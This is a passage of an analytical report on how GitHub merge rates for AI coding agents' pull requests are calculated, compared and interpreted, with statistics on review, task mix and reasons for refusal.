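The formula doesn't explain every disagreement either. LogicStar's merge rate for Google Jules was 93.0%, but Amplifying put it at 47.9% in August 2026. Recalculating LogicStar's rate over all opened pull requests lowers it only to 86.6%. The remaining gap of almost 40 points may come from changes over the year or from differences in which pull requests each tracker attributes to Jules. LogicStar's count includes many pull requests that people opened themselves, presumably after looking at the code.

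### Small samples

A merge rate from a small sample could easily have been different by chance. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. Nachuma and Zibran use the Wilson interval, which works better than the simpler plus-or-minus formula when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. For a rate *p* based on *n* pull requests, with *z* = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

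Maintainers merged 53 of Claude Code's 101 pull requests in the first version of AIDev-Pop, a rate of 52.5% with an interval from about 43% to 62%. They merged 74 of Cursor's 144, a rate of 51.4% with an interval from 43% to 59%. Because these intervals overlap almost entirely, Claude Code's one-point lead under the first formula is too small to show a real difference between the two agents.

Cursor's nine-point lead over Claude Code under the settled formula is still uncertain, because leaving out the open pull requests shrinks the samples to 86 for Claude Code and 105 for Cursor. The difference has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it could be zero or even favour Claude Code. Codex's 65.3% rate, based on 2,686 pull requests, has a margin of less than two points by the same calculation.

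A merge rate with a narrow confidence interval can still be unrepresentative. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 settled pull requests from Claude Code and found that 475 of them, or 83.8%, were merged, with an interval of 81% to 87%. In AIDev's first version, the settled rate for Claude Code is 61.6%, with an interval of 51% to 71%. Both rates describe settled pull requests from the same agent in 2025, but the intervals don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The two samples must contain different kinds of pull requests, and a confidence interval doesn't account for how a researcher found them.

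### Many pull requests from one repository

The Wilson interval assumes that the pull requests are independent, but those in the same repository aren't, because they share maintainers, tests and merge rules. If one project automatically merges 200 pull requests from an agent, the formula counts them as 200 separate pieces of evidence, even though they may mostly reflect a single decision to switch on auto-merge.

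Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the average number of pull requests per repository and *ρ* (rho) measures how similar the outcomes within a repository are. If *ρ* is 0, the pull requests are independent and no information is lost. If *ρ* is 1, every pull request in a repository has the same outcome, so each repository counts as a single observation. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent pull requests that would be equally informative.

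Devin's 2,729 pull requests in the first version average 21 per repository. With an assumed *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 5, so they give about as much information as 546 independent pull requests, and the margin of error grows from 1.9 points to 4.2. Codex has almost the same number of pull requests but fewer than six per repository, so its margin grows only from 1.8 points to 2.5. The true *ρ* could be higher or lower. Repositories also vary in size, and a few very busy ones would widen the margins further.

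This weakens the evidence for one of the reversals in the first AIDev paper's data. Copilot's settled rate is 4.1 points above Devin's. If all the pull requests were independent, the margin of error would be about 3.6 points, and Copilot's lead would be barely statistically significant. With the same assumed *ρ* of 0.2, the margin is closer to 6 points, and the lead could be due to chance. Copilot passed Devin in this dataset, but another set of repositories might well give a different order.

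Pinna and colleagues warn that their significance tests don't account for the possibility that some repositories may accept or reject pull requests regardless of quality, which can make differences look more certain than they are. The same caution applies to Rahman and colleagues, who report a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁶³ for the difference between Codex and Cursor. Codex's lead in that dataset is so large that it would probably remain significant after a correction, but a p-value that small depends on treating more than 23,000 pull requests as independent.

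Nachuma and Zibran adjust for repositories in their regression of factors associated with a merge, but not for their overall merge rate of 71.5%, so the interval they give for that rate, 71.0% to 72.0%, is too narrow. With an average of 12 pull requests per repository and the same assumed *ρ*, the interval would be nearly twice as wide.

One way to get a more realistic interval is to draw whole repositories at random, with repeats allowed, recalculate the merge rate, and do this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. A quicker check is to recalculate the rate without the busiest repository. If the rate moves by several percentage points, the original figure depended heavily on that repository.

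## Comparing one agent with another and with people

Two agents' merge rates may not be comparable even when calculated the same way, because their pull requests differ before a maintainer sees them. Developers discard some agents' failures in private but leave other agents' failures on GitHub. They also give the agents different tasks, in projects with different rules.

### When each agent opens its pull request

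Many failed Codex attempts never become pull requests, while failed Copilot attempts leave drafts behind. Luke Hoban pointed out in a June 2025 online discussion, *Tracking Copilot vs. Codex vs. Cursor vs. Devin PR Performance*, that each product creates its pull request at a different phase of the work. Copilot's agent opened its draft as soon as it started, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025).

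Hoban disclosed that he works on coding agents at GitHub, and his explanation suits his employer. GitHub's Copilot had the lowest merge rate in the first AIDev paper, which came out the following month. But LogicStar also advises readers of its own dashboard to be "very cautious" about treating merge rates as a sign of an agent's quality.

Suppose developers give 100 tasks to each of two agents, and each agent produces 60 usable results. The first agent opens a pull request for every task, so its merge rate is 60%. The second agent's users discard 35 of its 40 failures before opening a pull request, so its merge rate is 60 out of 65, or 92%. Even a much weaker agent, with only 40 usable results, would have a higher merge rate than the first, at 89%, if its users discarded 55 of its 60 failures.

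The same arithmetic shows how much private discarding it would take to explain an observed gap. In the later version of AIDev, Codex had a merge rate of 82.6% and Copilot 43.0%. If Codex were no better than Copilot, 43 of every 100 Codex tasks would end in a merge. Codex would still reach 82.6% if developers privately discarded about 48 of the other 57, or 84% of the failures. That is a lot, but not absurd for a tool that lets people try again easily. OpenAI may know the real number, but it isn't in the public data.

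Merge times suggest that much of the checking happens before a Codex pull request is opened. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) studied 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025 and found a median time to merge of half a minute for Codex and 24 minutes for people. Half a minute is too short to review most code, so developers probably read it earlier or not at all, but merge times can't show which.

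A better denominator than any count of pull requests would be the number of tasks that developers gave the agent, which outsiders can't see.

Since March 2026, Copilot has been able to work on a branch without opening a pull request, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). A developer can now read the changes, ask for more, and then decide whether to open a pull request. Copilot's failures can therefore go uncounted too, and its merge rate could rise without any improvement in its code. All of AIDev's data predate this change, whereas Amplifying's 68.2% for autumn 2026 comes from after it.

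### Which tasks each agent gets

Maintainers merge some kinds of work more often than others. In the 7,156 pull requests that Pinna and colleagues kept after filtering, the merge rate was 82.1% for documentation and 66.1% for new features. Across the common task types, it ranged from 84.0% for routine maintenance to 55.4% for performance improvements. Documentation may be easier to write well, or maintainers may check it less strictly.

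An agent's task mix can change its overall merge rate. Two equally good agents might both have a merge rate of 82.1% on documentation and 66.1% on features. If 80% of the first agent's pull requests are documentation and 20% are features, its overall rate is 78.9%. If the second agent has the opposite mix, its rate is 69.3%. The gap of almost ten points comes entirely from the difference in task mix.

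Standardisation removes this effect by calculating what each agent's merge rate would be if all of them had the same task mix:

Standardised rate = sum over all task types of (the type's share of the common mix × the agent's merge rate on that type)

With a common mix of half documentation and half features, both imaginary agents score 74.1%.

Rahman and colleagues give the number of pull requests and the merge rate for each agent and task type in AIDev-Pop, so the same calculation can be done for the real agents. In the table below, the common mix is each task type's share of all 33,549 pull requests across their ten task types. The first two columns were calculated for this report from their rounded rates, and the last column contains their own averages.

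| Agent | Own task mix | Common task mix | Every task type weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Cursor | 65% | 65% | 67% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 59% | 66% |
| Devin | 54% | 53% | 55% |
| Copilot | 43% | 43% | 45% |

Standardising the merge rates to a common task mix moves no agent's rate by more than about a point and leaves the ranking unchanged. Codex makes up most of that mix, but this doesn't explain the small changes, because Codex would still have a merge rate of about 83% with Copilot's task mix.

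The agents' task mixes are fairly similar. Features and bug fixes make up 65% to 80% of every agent's pull requests, and most agents have similar merge rates on the two. Merge rates differ much more between agents than between tasks. Codex's lowest rate on any task type, 68% for performance improvements, is higher than Copilot's highest, 63% for changes to automatic tests and builds. In the unfiltered data, task type explains almost none of the gap between Codex and Copilot, although Pinna and colleagues call it a dominant factor.

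This doesn't prove that the agents had equally difficult work, because the labels are broad. A "feature" could be a new button or a new payment system. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used a language model to summarise 9,428 agent pull requests from Python projects and grouped the summaries into 24 topics. Merge rates for user-interface changes were mostly between 60% and 80%. For changes that connect a program to a language model, they were about 60% or lower in at least one period. AIDev could label both kinds of change as features, so standardising by its labels wouldn't correct for an agent that got more of the harder kind.

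Many agent pull requests don't fit a single label. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that 39.9% of a sample of merged Claude Code pull requests served more than one purpose, such as adding a feature and its tests, compared with 12.2% of pull requests by people.

### Which agent leads on which task

A developer choosing an agent for bug fixes might want the merge rate for bug fixes alone. But two studies of AIDev-Pop name different leaders for the same task:

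| Task | Highest rate in Pinna and colleagues | Highest rate in Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New features | Claude Code, 72.6% | Codex, 81% |
| Bug fixes | Codex, 83.0% | Codex, 82% |
| Documentation | Claude Code, 92.3% | Codex, 92% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | Codex, 74.3% | Codex, 80% |
| Tests | Cursor, 77.8% | Codex, 84% |

Rahman and colleagues use every pull request, including open ones, and Codex leads on eight of their ten task types. Claude Code leads on build changes, but from a sample of only eight pull requests, and Cursor leads on changes to continuous integration, from a sample of only 16.

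Pinna and colleagues' filter lowers Codex's merge rate on tests from 84% to 59.6%, below Devin's 64.7%. Claude Code's lead on documentation is based on only 13 pull requests, of which maintainers merged 12. If they had merged one fewer, its rate would have been 85%. Its lead on features is based on a larger sample, about 73 pull requests, but the confidence interval for its merge rate still runs from about 61% to 82%.

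Only 6 of Pinna and colleagues' 64 tests showed a statistically significant difference between two agents on the same task after correction for multiple comparisons, and none of the six involved Claude Code. Five were for bug fixes, where Codex and Cursor both beat Copilot, and all three beat Devin. Cursor is described in the abstract as excelling at fixes, with 80.4%, but Codex has a higher figure in the results section, 83.0%.

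Devin is weak at bug fixes in both studies, with a merge rate of 45.6% in the filtered data and 43% in the full data. Copilot does better than Devin on fixes only in the filtered data. In the full data, Copilot's rate is 42%, a point below Devin's.

Any comparison between an old product and a new one should also cover the same weeks. Pinna and colleagues have 32 weeks of data for Devin, starting in December 2024, but only 11 or 12 for Copilot and Codex. Devin's merge rate rose from roughly 60% to 80% over those 32 weeks, so its early months pull its average down. Over the whole period, Devin's rate was 61.6% and Copilot's was 68.0%. In the 11 weeks when all five agents were active, both had a rate of 68.0%.

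### Which projects each agent works in

Some projects merge almost everything, and an agent with many users in those projects will have a high merge rate. To separate this effect from the agent's own, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a mixed model, a kind of regression that gives every repository its own baseline. They collected settled pull requests up to 20 November 2025 from Python projects with more than 100 stars. If *p* is the probability that maintainers merge a pull request, their model is:

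log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = constant + effect of the agent + effect of the period + effect of the repository

Each "period" is a quarter of the time between the first and last agent pull request in a repository. The model then estimates each agent's merge rate in a repository with an average baseline. The raw rates below are this report's own calculations from the counts of merged and closed pull requests.

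| Agent | Settled pull requests | Repositories | Raw merge rate | Estimate for a typical repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6,057 | 274 | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 50 | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Copilot | 1,259 | 123 | 69.4% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 541 | 52 | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 50 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

In the model's estimates, Claude Code overtakes Codex, and Cursor overtakes Copilot. Codex's rate falls by more than 16 points, probably because a large share of its pull requests came from projects that merge nearly everything it writes. The raw rate counts a project with 500 Codex pull requests 500 times as much as a project with one. The model's estimate is closer to what someone would experience trying the agent in a randomly chosen project.

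Neither change in the ranking is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for the gap between Claude Code and Codex, p = 0.95 for Cursor and Copilot). Claude Code's lead over Cursor, Copilot and Devin is significant. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues interpret Claude Code's estimate as a sign of stronger performance because the projects that use it tend to be larger and more complex. However, the model includes neither the type of task nor the stage at which the pull request was opened.

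There is also little overlap between the agents' projects. The repository counts in the table add up to 549, but only 489 of those repositories are distinct, so at most 60 had pull requests from more than one agent. Each of the rest had pull requests from only one agent, so the agent's effect can't be separated from the project's there. The model therefore relies on the assumption that projects using Claude Code would have had similar baselines to the others, and there is little in the data to test this.

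### Agents compared with people

In the first AIDev paper, people had a higher merge rate than every agent, with a lead over the agents of between 11.5 and 38.6 points. But that comparison covers only projects with at least 500 stars. Other collections give a different order, even when the formula is the same. All the rates in this table are merged pull requests divided by settled ones:

| Author | Li and colleagues: at least 500 stars | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues: Python, more than 100 stars | LogicStar: all public projects |
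|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.7% | about 85% | 80.3% |
| Codex | 75.4% | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| Claude Code | 61.6% | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Cursor | 70.5% | 53.8% | 83.7% |
| Copilot | 54.3% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| Devin | 50.3% | 37.8% | 74.1% |

People rank first in the most popular projects, second in the Python projects and fourth across all public projects. Their merge rate varies by only about five points, while Devin's varies by 36. LogicStar also notes that agents' merge rates tend to drop in more popular repositories, whereas people's are more stable. Whether agents do better than people therefore depends on which projects are in the sample.

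Popescu and colleagues found that the agents ranked in a similar order to LogicStar's. They collected between 14,000 and 21,000 pull requests for each of five agents and for people, spread over the same three months so that a few busy days or the most active agent wouldn't dominate. Claude Code and Codex had a higher share of all their opened pull requests merged than people did, while Copilot and Devin had a lower share. One of the study's authors works at GitHub.

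The projects again differ, with about 75% of Codex pull requests coming from repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of people's. Many of these are probably one-person projects, where people usually merge their own pull requests. Among the more popular repositories, Copilot's merge rate was about 27 percentage points below people's, although its merged pull requests took about as long to merge as theirs.

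Pooling the agents makes the comparison even less informative. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares AIDev-Pop's overall settled rate of 76.8% with a higher rate for 6,135 pull requests from people. Because about two-thirds of the agents' pull requests come from Codex, this mainly compares Codex with people. The types of work also differ. The third and fourth most common tasks are documentation and tests for agents, and build changes and routine maintenance for people.

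### The same developers with and without Claude Code

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* has a better human baseline than most studies. It compares 567 Claude Code pull requests from 157 projects with 567 human pull requests by the same developers in the same projects. This controls for factors such as how experienced the developer is, whether the maintainers trust them, and how strict the project is.

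| | Claude Code | Same developers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Merged without changes, as a share of those merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Merged without changes, as a share of all (calculated here) | 46% | 53% |

The gap in merge rates is 7.2 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points if the pull requests are independent. For Claude Code in AIDev's first version, the gap under the same formula is 21 points. Matching the developers and projects probably accounts for some of the difference between the two gaps, but how much is unclear because the samples come from different searches and the matched study includes projects with as few as ten stars.

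The 54.9% is the share of merged Claude Code pull requests that needed no further changes, so fewer than half of all the Claude Code pull requests were merged unchanged. The human figure isn't much higher. When changes were needed, the Claude Code and human pull requests did not differ by a statistically significant amount in the number of commits, lines or files involved.

Developers opened five of the 92 unmerged Claude Code pull requests only to run the automatic tests, so those five weren't failures. Another 59 had no explanation, so nobody can tell from the record whether the code was bad.

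The matching has weaknesses. To find enough human pull requests, the researchers went back as far as April 2024, while the Claude Code ones all date from February to April 2025. They also dropped 176 Claude Code pull requests they couldn't match with human ones, which probably excluded some of the developers who relied most on the agent. Everyone in the human group also used Claude Code, and some of their recent pull requests classed as human may contain agent code without the credit line.

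The developers chose which tasks to give to Claude Code, and matching can't correct for that. They may have kept the difficult work for themselves, or handed over chores they didn't mind abandoning. The study compares task types only for a sample of merged pull requests, in which 18.8% of the agent's and 4.5% of people's involved tests. Those figures don't show the mix of tasks before maintainers decided what to merge. Claude Code's pull requests were also larger, adding a median of 48 lines compared with 24.

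### The same maintainers with agents and people

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests meant to fix performance problems in the same repositories. Someone other than the author reviewed or commented on 89% of the agents' pull requests and 95% of people's, so maintainers weren't simply ignoring the agents. But maintainers approved only 35% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 53% of people's. Approved pull requests were equally likely to be merged whether an agent or a person wrote them.

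More than half of the human lead in merge rate comes from pull requests that no outsider approved, mostly merged by their own authors, although the study locates the agents' disadvantage at the approval step. Among pull requests without outside approval, 61% of the human ones were merged, compared with 12% of the agents'. In 88% of those human merges, the author merged the pull request. Merges without outside approval make up about 29% of all human pull requests and 8% of the agents', a difference of 21 points (calculated here). The difference in approved merges can't be more than 18 points.

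A person with write access can merge their own pull requests, while an agent with its own bot account usually has to wait for someone else to merge them. This raises the human merge rate regardless of code quality.

Maintainers may also treat the same code differently depending on who submits it. In the open-source project crewAI, maintainers merged a deletion of code submitted by a human, but the same deletion stalled at approval when a bot account submitted it. This is a rare case where the code itself can't explain the difference, but it doesn't prove prejudice, because the bot's version would have been redundant if the human's had already been merged.

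### What a fair comparison would need

Random assignment would solve most of these problems. Researchers would collect real tasks from many projects and assign each one at random to an agent or a person. With enough tasks, every agent would have about the same share of difficult work, strict maintainers and impatient users, and differences that nobody has thought to measure would also balance out.

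The merge rate would then be the number of merges divided by the number of tasks assigned. In the earlier example, both agents would score 60%, because the 35 failures discarded in private would count toward the total. Every task would also need the same deadline.

A project can normally merge only one solution to a task, so if several agents were given the same task, all but one would count as failures, even if their solutions were just as good. To compare agents fairly, researchers would have to give each task to a single agent, or ask maintainers which of the solutions they would be willing to merge. Hiding the author's name would help in either case, because otherwise the result would partly measure what maintainers think of AI code.

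Such a trial would be large but possible. It would need about 350 independent tasks per agent (calculated here) to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between merge rates of 60% and 70%, and more if many tasks came from the same projects.

None of the comparisons above assigned tasks at random. The closest study that did is a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, which randomly chose the tasks on which experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers were 19% slower with AI, as Pinna and colleagues mention. The trial measured working time, not merge rates, and didn't compare one agent with another.

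Without random assignment, the best available option is to compare agents and people within the same repositories. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) does this using only repositories with at least ten pull requests from each group. It uses no more than the 200 most recent agent pull requests from any one repository, so that a few busy projects can't dominate.

The design also includes a placebo test, which repeats the comparison using the size of the pull requests instead of their outcomes. An author sets the size before review begins, so review can't have caused a difference in size. If agents and people differ in size too, their pull requests were probably different from the start, and a gap in their merge rates may have little to do with how maintainers treated them.

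## What reviewers check before they merge or refuse

The best reason to treat a merge as evidence is that the people who accept the code, or their colleagues, will have to maintain it and fix any problems later. They therefore have good reason to refuse code that would make the project harder to work on, even if it passes every test. A benchmark such as SWE-bench would accept that code because it only runs the tests.

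Reviewers also know things about a project that its tests don't cover. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, gives an example from the open-source project Phoenix, where an agent had edited the documentation. A reviewer commented that people more often use another version of the documented function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. The documentation wasn't wrong, so no test would have failed. Farrag searched 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests for names of existing code outside the proposed change and found them in 6.5%. The true share is probably higher, because the search misses many such references. According to earlier research that Farrag cites, most defects reviewers find affect how easy code is to understand and change, not what it visibly does.

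A reviewer can also catch a test that passes by chance. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology start-up, describes an engineer who ran the tests for an agent's pull request on their own machine. One test failed in three of five runs, although the automatic check had passed. The team fixed it before merging.

All this depends on somebody examining the code, and most agent pull requests have no record that anyone did.

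### How many have a recorded review

In the first version of AIDev-Pop, Li and colleagues found no explicit review for 58.2% of agent pull requests and 75.3% of human ones, so by this measure maintainers review agents' code more often than people's.

The human figure is probably too high. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that only 34.5% of human pull requests had no recorded review. Their sample seems to be the same one, because the 5,574 pull requests they kept and the 1,044 they removed as written by bots or coding agents add up to the 6,618 in Li and colleagues' breakdown by task. Even if none of the removed pull requests had a review, only about 45% of the original sample would lack one (calculated here). Duma and colleagues downloaded review records that were missing from AIDev, which may explain much of the difference.

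For agents, Duma and colleagues used the 33,596 pull requests in the later version of AIDev-Pop:

| Recorded review | Share of agent pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| AI reviewers only | 22.7% |
| At least one person | 15.9% |

A few busy projects have a large effect on these shares. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one repository, mochilang/mochi, accounts for 8,913 of the pull requests. If none of those had a review, about 47% of the remaining pull requests would lack one (calculated here).

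The difference in human review between agent and human pull requests mostly disappears within the same projects, where Duma and colleagues found a recorded human contribution to the review of 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 1.6% of their comments on human work. Most of the rest counted as human review, but that category includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). A person therefore wrote a real assessment of fewer than 30% of the agent pull requests.

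The AI reviewer often comes from the same company as the agent. Li and colleagues found that GitHub's own review bot wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. They warn that such a reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent.

Amplifying's *Autonomy* has more recent figures, from a sample of merged agent pull requests from 7 May to 5 June 2026. In repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars, 44.3% of 230 merged pull requests had no human reviewer, with a margin of error of about six points. Amplifying labels the data a preview.

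| Agent | Human review in those repositories | Human review in all sampled repositories | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 60.0% | 4.3 hours |
| Copilot | 78.3% | 68.3% | 43 minutes |
| Devin | 41.7% | 18.3% | 17 minutes |
| Codex | 38.7% | 24.2% | 11 minutes |
| Jules | 37.5% | 26.7% | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 24.2% | 25 minutes |

Amplifying sampled 120 pull requests per agent, each from a different repository, so no busy project can dominate. But the first column may be based on as few as ten pull requests for some agents. Equal samples also give Cursor as much weight as Claude Code, which was opening about 16 times as many pull requests. Weighting the first column by the agents' weekly counts from early June lowers the reviewed share from 55.7% to roughly 38% (calculated here), so most agent pull requests merged in these repositories that month probably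 had no recorded human review.

### Reading that leaves no trace

Someone may have read the code even if the pull request shows no review. A maintainer can read every line on GitHub and merge without writing anything. The developer may also have read the code before opening the pull request, or discussed it in a chat channel. Duma and colleagues also count a pull request as unreviewed if it has an approval but no comment, because they couldn't distinguish these cases from the rest.

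Whether anyone reviewed the code before the merge matters more when an agent wrote it. A person who merges their own unreviewed work at least understands it, because they wrote it, but if nobody reads an agent's code before the merge, there may be nobody who understands it.

Self-merges are common among both agent and human pull requests. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, the same account opened and merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of the human ones. The agent figure is probably too low. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, so the figure leaves out developers who merge work they assigned to those agents.

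A recorded approval doesn't prove that the reviewer read the code carefully either. At the start-up in *Who Approved This?*, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone fixed a misleading figure. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and the team merged both pull requests without the fix. The engineer said that in a typical approval, an agent read the code and a person checked the agent's findings, then decided, but only the approval is in the record. Some reviewers did raise objections. After approval became compulsory for everyone, they requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests, up from 2.7%.

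### What the time to merge can show

Li and colleagues report a median time to merge of 18 minutes for Codex and 3.9 hours for people. These times include waiting as well as reading, so they set an upper limit on how long anyone spent on the pull request after it was opened. A change merged after two days may have been discussed throughout, or a maintainer may have spent two minutes on it after a weekend away.

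Fast merges aren't typical of every agent. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between merge times for people's pull requests and those from Cursor (2.4 hours) or Claude Code (6.9 hours). In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers merged agents' pull requests faster than people's overall, but the effect size was negligible. Agents' pull requests also had more comments, which the researchers interpret as closer engagement by reviewers, though some of those comments may be requests for corrections.

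Refusals can be quick too. The median refused Codex pull request was open for 2.4 hours, compared with 27.6 hours for a human one. Li and colleagues suggest that Codex's changes are often either clearly right or clearly wrong. Alternatively, the developers who started the tasks may have closed the pull requests as soon as they saw the results.

### One developer at a time

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) covers 25,264 settled pull requests from Codex, Copilot and Claude Code in AIDev-Pop and lists everyone who reviewed, discussed, edited, merged or closed each one. For 78.9% of the pull requests, a single developer did all the human work, both reviewing and contributing code, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. The share rises to nearly nine in ten when it includes pull requests with one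 reviewer who didn't change the agent's code.

The 78.9% figure is better evidence that no second person was involved than that the first person read and edited the code. Raida and Hou count whoever merged or closed the pull request as a participant, so a developer who only pressed the merge button probably counts. They also treat a commit as human if it has no agent or bot name attached, which could include an agent's work under the developer's own name. Duma and colleagues found a recorded human review for only 15.9% of a set that overlaps heavily with Raida and Hou's.

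Raida told Help Net Security that pull requests were merged at nearly the same rate with one reviewer (81.2%) as with several people involved (80.3%). A second reviewer may rarely find a reason to refuse, or may find problems that the agent or a developer then fixes. Single reviewers most often handled features, while groups most often handled bug fixes. Second reviewers also weren't assigned at random, so the similar rates don't show that a second reviewer is useless.

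Human attention is associated with merging. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 68.4% of pull requests with comments only from people were merged, compared with 45.2% of those with comments only from review bots. About 20% of the bot-only group had stalled, twice the share in the human group (calculated here). A human comment probably shows that somebody wants the change, so the comment itself may not cause the merge. Nachuma and Zibran found that reviewer engagement had the strongest association with merging of all the factors they tested.

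A long review discussion is a worse sign for an agent's pull request than for a human's. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, each extra reviewer comment raised the odds of a merge by 2.7% for human pull requests but lowered them by 2.8% for agent ones. Many comments on an agent's work may mean it needs a lot of correction.

### Maintainers judge code that passed the tests

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would merge code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench benchmark that people had checked for unfair tests. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for up to 95 old issues. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests. The other 31 seem to be failing patches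 that METR included to check whether the tests were too strict.

The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The results therefore don't cover current agents.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers then reviewed the patches on GitHub without being told who or what had written them. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each refusal. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted 68% of them.

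METR used that 68% to adjust the models' scores:

Adjusted merge rate = share of the model's patches that maintainers accepted ÷ 0.68

For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted has an adjusted rate of 50%. This adjustment assumes that maintainers would reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the original human ones.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic test score. METR concludes that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Its figures imply that maintainers refused about 62% of these patches before the adjustment and 44% after it (calculated here).

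Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, even though they passed the tests. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were in code quality alone, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches that failed the tests. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

This is the strongest evidence that maintainers apply standards that tests don't check. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. Among 27 issues where maintainers looked at failing patches, METR found only one with a valid patch.

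But the study doesn't measure how often such patches would eventually be merged. Each model had one attempt, while on GitHub a request for changes often leads to another version. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that 45% of merged Claude Code pull requests needed changes first. METR also says better instructions could probably fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers' job was harder because they had no automatic checks to consult, but METR made acceptance easier by telling them to ignore missing tests.

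### The same patch, two decisions

The projects had originally merged all 47 human patches, yet the maintainers approved only about 32 of them on a second review. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, by this report's calculation. METR's published error margins don't include that uncertainty.

Part of the drop is regression to the mean. METR chose patches that had already been approved once, and some of those were probably borderline cases that happened to get a lenient reviewer, so some will fail a second review. The maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so they disagreed mostly about finishing touches. Standards may also have changed since the original merge, in which case some of the different decisions reflect the new standards rather than chance.

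The gap between test scores and adjusted merge rates also varied by project, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer in the study, so we can't tell whether their larger gaps reflect the project's standards or that maintainer's own strictness.

A single merge or refusal is weak evidence of code quality. A rate based on hundreds of decisions is more reliable because lenient and strict decisions partly cancel out, but inconsistent decisions can still make agents look more alike than they are. Suppose one agent produces good patches 60% of the time and another 80%. If maintainers accept 68% of the good patches and none of the bad ones, the merge rates are 41% and 54%, so a 20-point difference in quality shows up as a gap of about 14 points.

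### Why pull requests are refused

A merge rate counts every pull request closed without a merge as the same kind of failure. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, researchers read 353 refused agent pull requests and looked for the cause in the comments, test results and history:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent's work failed, for example because tests failed or a reviewer said it didn't work | 35.7% |
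| Workflow reasons, such as duplicates, inactivity, trial runs or the wrong place to submit | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 33.1% |

The agent's code was at fault in at least 35.7% of the refusals. If it was also at fault in all the unexplained refusals, the share would be 68.8%.

The mix of causes affects how the agents compare. Only 24% of Devin's refusals were clear failures of its work, compared with 48% of Codex's. Applying the shares from the sample to all the pull requests in the study gives these merge rates (calculated here):

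| What counts as a failure | Codex | Devin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal | 71.0% | 53.6% | 17 points |
| Clear failures and unexplained refusals | 74.7% | 67.8% | 7 points |
| Clear failures only | 83.7% | 82.7% | 1 point |

Workflow closures account for between 10 and 16 points of the 17-point gap, depending on what happened in the unexplained cases. These figures are uncertain because the samples are small, with 113 refusals for Codex and 153 for Devin. Even so, removing workflow closures changes the comparison far more than most choices of formula would.

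*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* examined 109 refused pull requests from each of five agents and from people, and found that 32.1% of Devin's were closed for inactivity. Some of these were closed by Devin itself, which can close its own pull requests when nobody responds, in one case after more than seven days. A dashboard counts such a closure as a refusal, even though no maintainer rejected the pull request.

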